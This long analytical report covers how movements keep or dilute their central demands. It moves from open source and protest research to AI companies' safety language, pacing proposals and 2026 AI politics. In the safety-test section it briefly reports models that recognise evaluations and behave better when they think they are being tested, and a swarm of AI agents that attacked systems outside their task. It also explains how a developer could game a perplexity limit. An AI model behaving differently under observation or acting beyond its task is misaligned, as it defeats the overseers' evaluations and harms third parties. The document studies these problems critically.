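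In 1998 Netscape, which made a popular web browser, announced that it would publish its source code. Some programmers saw a chance to win over other businesses. They began saying "open source", partly because "free" suggested that the software cost nothing, and they argued that openness produces better and cheaper software. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which published a ten-point definition and started approving licences that met it. A licence must, for example, allow anyone to use the software for any purpose, even to compete with its author.

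Stallman objected that the "open source" label turned free software from a moral cause into a way of writing software. The two camps accept nearly the same licences, so the movement's demands survived almost intact, but the reasons for them changed, and sometimes that mattered. TiVo sold video recorders that ran on Linux, a free operating system, and published the code as the licence required, but the machines would not run any version that their owners had altered. Stallman's foundation rewrote its licence in 2007 to prevent this. Linus Torvalds, who had created Linux and cared more about getting good code back, kept the old licence.

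Open source has since spread to nearly all commercial software. Black Duck, a software security company, found it in 97 per cent of the 965 commercial codebases it audited in 2024. The definition has still held up fairly well. In 2021 Elastic, which makes search software, adopted licences that stopped cloud companies from selling its product as a service. The OSI said publicly that one of them was not an open-source licence, and Amazon continued the last open version as OpenSearch. In 2024 Elastic added an OSI-approved licence and announced that its software was open source again. The OSI achieved this without a trademark on "open source", which it had given up trying to register in 1999.

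AI models are a harder test, because the source code is only a small part of what makes a model work. A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts while processing huge amounts of training data. Anyone with the weights can run and adapt the model, but can't see the data used to train it. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023 and called it open source. The licence banned some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so the model plainly didn't meet the OSI's definition.

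In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but not the data itself. Meta thought this was too strict, while Perens and other veterans of the movement thought it was too lax. The OSI replied that developers often can't legally share their data, as with medical records.

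The critics have a stronger case about the freedom to study than about the freedom to change. Checking whether a model was trained on the answers to a test requires the training data, but programmers routinely adapt models using only the weights. Several developers now avoid the dispute by calling such models "open-weight", which helps a little to preserve the definition. The European Commission also helped in 2025 by advising that a model whose licence restricts large users doesn't qualify for the open-source exemptions in the EU's AI law.

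### Three protections and where they failed

The landmine campaign benefited from making a demand that outsiders could check, since a government either stockpiles antipersonnel mines or does not. But governments can satisfy a checkable demand by changing what they count. In 1970 the UN set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. The donors' own rules let them include the cost of housing refugees in the donor country during the refugees' first year there. In 2022 Britain spent about 29 per cent of its aid budget this way. It reported aid of 0.51 per cent of national income, but the figure would have been about 0.36 per cent without the refugee costs. Outsiders could still check the reported figure, but it no longer measured only what poor countries received.

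Controlling the definition of a movement's central term is supposed to prevent dilution. The Open Source Initiative could tell Elastic that its licence didn't qualify as open source, while nobody could rule on what "defund the police" meant. But the body in control may loosen the definition or, like the USDA with "organic", stop others from tightening it. The movement then has only one body to defend against opponents who want to change the definition, but those opponents also have only one body to target.

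Dissenters who can leave have some protection against a captured organisation. Open-source licences make leaving unusually easy because they let dissatisfied programmers copy the whole program and continue it under another name, as Amazon did. Political dissenters usually have to start again with much less. Britain's Independent Labour Party left the Labour Party in 1932 because it wanted to remain a socialist party that voted as it chose. Its membership fell from 16,773 to 4,392 in three years. The breakaway fair trade labels have had similar but milder trouble.

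### Does a radical flank help?

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics. It might protect an idea by preserving demands that moderates have dropped, and by making the moderates look reasonable, so that they feel less need to concede anything. Researchers have mainly tested whether it makes the moderates look reasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one campaign group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years, and it either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate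 group and rated it. The table compares ratings of the moderate group when the first group used radical tactics and when it used peaceful ones. The last column divides the difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) because the two experiments used different scales.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group radical | Other group peaceful | Difference in standard deviations |
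|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.44 | 4.09 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support | 73.2 | 69.3 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification | 59.0 | 53.8 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act | 53.1 | 48.9 | 0.13 |

These effects are real but small. With a difference of 0.14, a person who had read about radical tactics would rate the moderates higher than a person who hadn't in about 54 per cent of random pairings, compared with 50 per cent if tactics made no difference. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain of 0.24.

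The radical group's agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. So a group could apparently state a movement's demand in full and campaign for it peacefully without harming or helping the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely. A British study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, published in 2024, looked at a real campaign. For five days in November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,415 people before and after. When people's awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by one point on the survey's scale, their support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, tended to rise by 0.09 points and their identification with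 it by 0.14.

Over the same period, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. By the study's own estimates, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil can explain only about a third of the increase in average support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which at 0.09 per point accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. A UN climate conference began that week and may explain much of the rest. The study also had no control group, and people who followed the news closely may have become more aware of both organisations.

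The survey found no sign that awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, though chance could easily explain it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested tactics such as blocking public transport and found that they lowered support for climate policies and did not increase support for a moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two smaller experiments with invented newspaper articles. Radicals increased support for the moderates in one, but in the other the only effect was lower support for the radicals themselves. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, suggests that moderates gain more if they publicly distance themselves from the radicals.

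These studies measure how much people like the moderates, but none measures what the moderates later ask for. If a moderate group became more popular and then weakened its demand, the radical flank would still count as a success in these experiments. Distancing might even encourage weaker demands, since a group that keeps saying it isn't radical may find it awkward to repeat the movement's more ambitious claims.

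Radicals can also provoke governments into restricting everyone's protests. Parliament passed the Public Order Act 2023 after several years of disruptive climate protests. The act created new offences and gave the police wider powers to search people at any protest, including peaceful marches by moderate groups. In July 2024 a court sent five people to prison for four to five years for planning the M25 protests, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Just Stop Oil gave up disruptive protest in 2025.

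### Winning and then losing again

The sociologists Bert Useem and Jack Goldstone distinguish a victory, in which a movement changes its target's conduct or leadership, from a success, in which other important groups come to accept the change. A movement can win a victory with its core idea intact and still lose the benefits if it turns enough of those groups against it.

Their main example compares two American universities. At the University of Missouri in 2015, Black students protested against racism on campus and demanded that the president resign. He had ignored them for weeks. After one student went on hunger strike and the football team refused to play, the president and the head of the main campus both resigned. The university also promised money and staff for diversity. But state legislators were furious, and by 2018 they had cut the university's funding by almost 20 per cent. The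 number of Black first-year students fell by 41 per cent in two years.

Yale students wanted to rename a college that honoured John C. Calhoun, a leading defender of slavery. The university first refused. It then asked a committee to write general rules for renaming buildings, and a second committee applied them to Calhoun. By the time Yale changed the name in 2017, many staff and former students could accept the decision. The number of Black first-year students rose by 27 per cent over two years.

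Useem and Goldstone concede that Yale is rich and private, while Missouri depends on a legislature that already disliked it. They also chose the two cases knowing how each had ended, so their comparison can't show how often a confrontational victory backfires. Their wider examples give the theory mixed support. They expected same-sex marriage to last in the United States because public opinion had shifted, and so far it has. Americans opposed it by 57 to 35 per cent in 2001 and supported it by 62 to 32 per cent in 2017. They also cited the 2010 health insurance law, which Democrats passed narrowly, as a victory that opponents were undoing. Republicans abolished its penalty for people without insurance, but they failed to repeal the law in 2017 and most of it is still in force.

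The theory partly fits the landmine treaty. Campaigners won over most of the world's governments, and that agreement lasted more than 25 years. Russia never joined, and its invasion of Ukraine gave the five departing countries their reason to leave. But the campaigners could hardly have won Russia's signature in 1997 without the kind of exceptions they had refused the United States.

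## How AI companies and governments use the language of AI safety

No treaty or licence sets out what a company must do before it can describe its work as AI safety, whereas governments that wanted exceptions to the landmine ban had to stay out of the treaty or leave it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most powerful AI systems, both warn that people could lose control of such systems. Since September 2026, both have also adopted part of the demand to slow AI down.

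### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or conduct as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce that risk. Some AI ethicists were using the word by 2018, but it spread among people worried about AI extinction risk after a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, where it was compared to greenwashing. The main example there was a new company that was training AI models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". This work would clearly make AI more capable, but the argument that it would also make AI safer was weak. As AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to describe their projects as safety work.

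People in AI companies and governments who use the language of AI safety aren't necessarily lying. One participant left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later decided they had been looking for something that resembled a contribution to safety.

Safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a 2023 forum post, pointed out that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is. Informed people disagree, for example, about whether making a chatbot less biased is a useful step towards controlling AI or a distraction from it.

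### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a measurable version of the problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used the weighted combination of these scores that captured the most variation between models as each model's capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on a safety test correlated with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that capability accounts for about 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variation in the safety ranking.

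Scores on many safety tests, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore raise its scores just by training a larger model, and report the increase as progress on safety. Scores on tests of whether a model resists deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards correlated much less with capability. More capable models did worse on safety tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, because they had more of it.

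A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer harmful answers, and the richest companies may do more work on both capability and safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a test measures safety, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

Later work found that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, a problem that these correlations can't detect. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But its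 outputs also referred more often to being tested, and it behaved better when it classed a situation as a test, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

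These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security might reasonably choose not to describe it in public, much as greenhushing companies improve without publicising it. An overall score also combines promises that are easy to keep with ones that are hard, so a company could score 83 per cent and still fail on the commitment that mattered most.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, has experts grade AI companies on their conduct as well as their plans. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies got more than a D for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The institute campaigns on this issue and is not neutral, but the low grades are hard to dismiss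 because the companies themselves say that nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling such AI.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by revising it first. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the original form of that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. He may well be right, but the 2023 promise was valuable because it would have bound Anthropic in that situation. Scoring a company only against its current policy would miss this change.

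### What outside evaluators got to see

The best evidence that AI companies act on their safety language is the access they have given to outsiders. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove confidential details. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can also publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay.

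METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early idea of how much the public gains from this access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That's a sensible reason if the aim is to slow AI down, but readers can't check the conclusions without the evidence. Checking is especially important here because METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic did at least allow METR to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence left out.

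Anthropic has also started publishing figures on its own pace of AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies agree to slow down. If the figures stay the same after such an agreement, outsiders will have good evidence that it had no practical effect.

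Evaluators can find and report a problem, but the tasks Anthropic has proposed for them don't include stopping a training run. This is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation, a public share of responsibility without power. Evaluators would have some power if a government, or the company's own board, had to act on what they find.

### From a pause to "pacing"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for progressively more AI regulation during 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory testing for several dangers, including loss of control.

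By September, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

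Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the weak models available, much as nobody could learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now because today's models show the problems researchers need to study. This is a real argument about timing, and it would explain why he changed his position. It applies less well to governments, which could have used extra time in 2023 to train inspectors and write laws.

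In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also proposed laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

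Pause campaigners want stronger measures. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. PauseAI, a campaign group that began the same year, wants a treaty that halts development of the most powerful systems until it can be done safely and under democratic control.

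| Pause campaigners' demand | Companies' version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training more powerful systems | Slow down, or stop at each limit until safeguards are ready | Changed |
| Independent checks | Evaluators inside companies, and audits | Kept |
| Show that a system is safe before going further | Show "sufficient safeguards" at each limit | Kept, but without an agreed standard |
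| A government moratorium if companies refuse | Laws that include speed limits | Changed |
| A treaty that halts development everywhere | Coordination with rival governments where possible | Halt dropped |

The companies have kept the parts of the demand that let them continue, and the public can easily miss the difference. On 14 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay on pacing came out, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, which described company heads as calling for a "pause". Amodei had ruled out a pause in his essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his own reply to the calls for pacing, also said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

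Many of the companies' founders came from the same circle as their critics, which makes it harder than usual to say who is co-opting whom. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asks listeners to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as two branches of a "fossil fuel community". Anthropic's founders already accepted much of the core idea when they started the company, unlike the agency Selznick studied, which had to bring outsiders in.

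### The argument over a yardstick

An agreement to slow down needs some measure of how far a model has got. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next word-piece (or token) a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *n* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

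A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could cheat such a limit. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a milder version is harder to spot. To make a perplexity of 10 look like 11, a developer need only make one token in every hundred about 14,000 times less likely, because ln(1.1) × 100 is about 9.5 and *e*⁹·⁵ is roughly 14,000.

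The measure also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity). GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, so a limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed a more capable model.

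In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. But he objected that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

If companies store up eight months' worth of progress in this way during a 12-month limit, and can use all of it as soon as the limit ends, the real delay is four months. Larsen and his colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants AI development to slow down. They would limit research on training methods too. They still support a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve a standard once it existed.

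The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point as long as the proposal has no agreed number and nobody to enforce it. Kaplan's objections identify ways around a limit, so addressing them would mostly make it stricter. But if the companies spend a year arguing about the best measure, there will be no limit during that year.

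### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies have invented or exaggerated the danger of AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this charge. One is that the companies are advertising their products, since an AI that could kill everyone would also seem able to do a firm's paperwork. Another is that they are drawing attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The third is that they want rules that only a few large companies can satisfy.

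Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also points out that the companies' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be very stupid.

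The first two arguments are strong evidence against the claim that companies made the danger up. They are weaker evidence against the charge that companies use it to seek rules that benefit them, because someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still favour the response that suits their company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

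Compulsory testing can also favour large companies. If it costs $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its sales on testing, while one with sales of $100 million spends 20 per cent. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers. Some of Amodei's other positions are the opposite of what a company would probably ask for if it wanted only a monopoly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

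A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its sincerity than its warnings. Suppose 90 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of cynical ones would issue a warning. A warning then multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by only 1.5. If 30 per cent of sincere companies and 3 per cent of cynical ones would give up a large sum for safety, seeing one do so multiplies the odds by ten. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead many times. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

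Some of the most convincing warnings about AI come from people who left AI companies and don't appear to profit from giving them. Daniel Kokotajlo had no obvious commercial motive when he quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, since refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Fight for the Future shows that people don't have to settle the question of motives first. Its director, Evan Greer, says that people can't trust the companies to regulate themselves but should believe them about the danger. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to write strict rules that neither entrench the largest companies nor undermine open-source models. The last condition may be hard to meet, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights. A rule strict enough to prevent a catastrophe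 might therefore have to forbid publishing the weights of some models.

### Governments and "guardrails"

Governments also talk about safety more readily than they require it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for early government access to the most powerful models under a voluntary framework. Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory. In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails". About two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". By Amodei's account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has also advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry, but this does not oblige companies to take them.

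On 12 June the same administration's Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't allow their return until 1 July. This was binding and expensive, although the executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But nobody has published the standard that officials applied, so companies can't prepare for it and the public can't tell whether they applied it for safety or for some other reason.

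The European Union has put more of its demands into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which would make breaking the rules expensive if the Commission is willing to impose fines that large.

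## What happens to the idea of AI extinction risk in mass politics

American voters heard much more about AI in the 2026 election campaign than in earlier ones, but little of it was about extinction. A broad coalition published a declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and two members of Congress introduced a bill to impose one. Candidates attacked technology companies in advertisements, and dozens of towns voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

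### Four claims that make up the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their case rests on four claims, and so does that of most pause campaigners:

1. AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. The danger includes systems that pursue goals nobody intended, as well as people who misuse AI.
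3. No known method reliably controls systems far more capable than people.
4. The danger does not depend on who owns the systems.

The word "anyone" in the book's title expresses the fourth claim. The listed claims are only about the danger, so someone can accept all of them and still oppose a pause, for instance because they expect China to keep developing AI.

People who miss one of the claims may accept a remedy that doesn't address the danger. Someone who has never heard the second may think only of terrorists using chatbots, and feel safe once companies screen their customers. Someone who has never heard the third will probably assume that engineers can fix the problem when it arises. Someone who doesn't know the fourth may think it is enough to hand AI to a more trustworthy owner.

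### What the declaration and the bill contain

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, which a coalition ratified in New Orleans in January. The campaign's website of the same name lists supporters including teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign mainly about extinction.

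One principle would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute had organised a public statement with almost the same demand in October 2025, and the demand remained after new allies joined. It is now one of 33 principles, and the others cover subjects such as monopolies, privacy, addictive chatbots and legal liability. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the list, and a union may have signed because of one or two items.

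The word "extinction" does not appear. The closest passages are demands that humanity remain in control and that AI not irreversibly limit people's say over their future. Another principle forbids companies to design systems that can resist shutdown or improve themselves. This treats resistance to shutdown as a design choice, but the second claim is that a system might resist even if nobody designed it to.

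In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a stronger demand, a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the definition also covers humanity's destruction. The ban would apply to every person and organisation, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

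Sanders presented the bill to the public a little differently. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as a way to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The words "machines humans cannot control" come close to the third claim, but a reader could infer from "stop AI oligarchs" that other builders would be safer.

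The table compares the four claims with both texts and with the year's advertisements and ballot measures. The comparison is original to this report, and another reader might reasonably change some entries.

| Claim | Declaration | Sanders and Casar bill | Main themes of advertisements | Data-centre measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could kill or disempower humanity | Loss of control, but not death | Stated | Absent | Absent |
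| Systems may pursue goals nobody intended | Hinted at | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| No known method of control is reliable | Implied | Stated in the press release | Absent | Absent |
| The danger does not depend on the owner | Ban covers everyone, but the preamble blames companies | Ban covers everyone, but the press release blames "oligarchs" | Blame falls on particular owners | Limits mostly cover any owner, for other reasons |

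### Advertisements and data centres

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about "tech accountability". Democrats ran them in 125 races and Republicans in 28, so both parties ran them in at least 17. The advertisements most often linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said data centres were pushing up people's bills.

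These figures can't show how many candidates talked about extinction. The researchers searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", so the search could easily have missed a candidate who said only that superintelligent AI might kill everyone. The group noticed some candidates warning of AI's dangers but doesn't count them separately. It is also an advocacy group that endorsed the declaration and wants Democrats to keep using this message.

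The ballot measures had even less to do with the four claims. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 41 measures dealt with data centres, and that in 40 of these votes people chose to halt, suspend or ban the centres. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on big developers that seek tax breaks.

A town can slow AI development by blocking data centres, even if no one there worries about extinction. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a company can satisfy voters who want only lower electricity bills by paying for its own power station, and then go on training larger models.

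Legislation on data centers can incorporate the idea of AI extinction risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Its findings begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. Cheaper electricity alone would not end the moratorium.

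### The case against building a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that most public support for regulating AI comes from worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big companies. He predicted that a popular movement would have to appeal to those worries to recruit, and that they would gradually become its main focus because they are easier to campaign on than extinction risk.

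His second prediction was that the movement would get stuck with outdated demands. He thought people commit to a vague idea and a specific request, and changing the request feels like betrayal. But researchers keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10²⁵ computing operations for training a model, would have been defending something unworkable by 2025.

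Leaders of an AI movement would have trouble convincing members that a new demand was better than the old one, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because changes in the number of deaths were visible to everyone.

Leicht also thought organising would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed opposition to it came from ordinary people. If funders had visibly built that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He preferred narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as artists on copyright, or Encode, a youth organisation that has worked against sexual images of children.

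The advertisements fit his first prediction, but "capture" doesn't quite describe what happened, because most people who voted against data centres had never belonged to an AI safety movement. They had their own complaints, and safety groups had to decide whether to join them. Staying away would not have stopped the ballot measures. Leicht's narrow groups wouldn't have spread the four claims either, since an artist doesn't learn about controlling superintelligence by winning a copyright case.

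His second prediction has some early support. The Sanders and Casar bill also covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Campaigners who want to halt AI at its current level may not mind, but a legislator who supported the bill to prevent some future system might hesitate to outlaw one that constituents already use. The declaration's demand should hold up better over time, because it depends on whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, not on a particular level of ability.

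### Starting from jobs, children and data centres

Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the campaign group Humans First, argues that Congress is going to pass laws on AI and that groups with voters behind them will shape those laws, so safety advocates who avoid mass politics will be left out. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms". The underlying problem, in his view, is unaccountable billionaires who are trying to gather enormous power.

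John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, agrees on the tactics but has a different goal. His main worry is extinction, and he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to get people to it, by approaching parents about children and neighbours about data centres. He says campaigning directly on extinction hasn't achieved much. A San Francisco protest in March 2026 that called on companies to stop the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

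Using a related issue such as data centres to draw people towards concern about extinction is frame extension, with the usual risk that people who join for the added cause never take up the original one. Whether it works depends on how many of them come to understand all four claims that make up the idea. Suppose a campaign about extinction recruits 50,000 people and 60 per cent of them, or 30,000, reach that understanding. A campaign about data centres that recruits a million people does better only if more than 3 per cent of them do.

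Reaching even three per cent will take effort, because somebody has to tell the recruits about the other claims. A campaign that is winning on data centres has little reason to spend time on a subject that might divide its members. No study has followed people who joined over jobs or electricity bills to see what they believe about AI a year later, so for now Sherman's argument is a reasonable guess.

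McCoy and Sherman also need different things from the same recruits. A recruit who has learned to distrust AI billionaires already understands the main point if the underlying problem is unaccountable power. If the problem is extinction, that recruit has learned one reason to regulate companies but may not have heard any of the four claims.

### Saying it outright

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, thinks that safety groups gave up on warning people directly about extinction risk before trying it. ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence. In an essay in early 2026, he argued that most lawmakers and members of the public had never heard the case for extinction risk, so they had never rejected it. Policy groups chose more respectable subjects and told ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction.

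According to Alfour, ControlAI later briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign. The statement they support refers to the risk of extinction from AI. It also states that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

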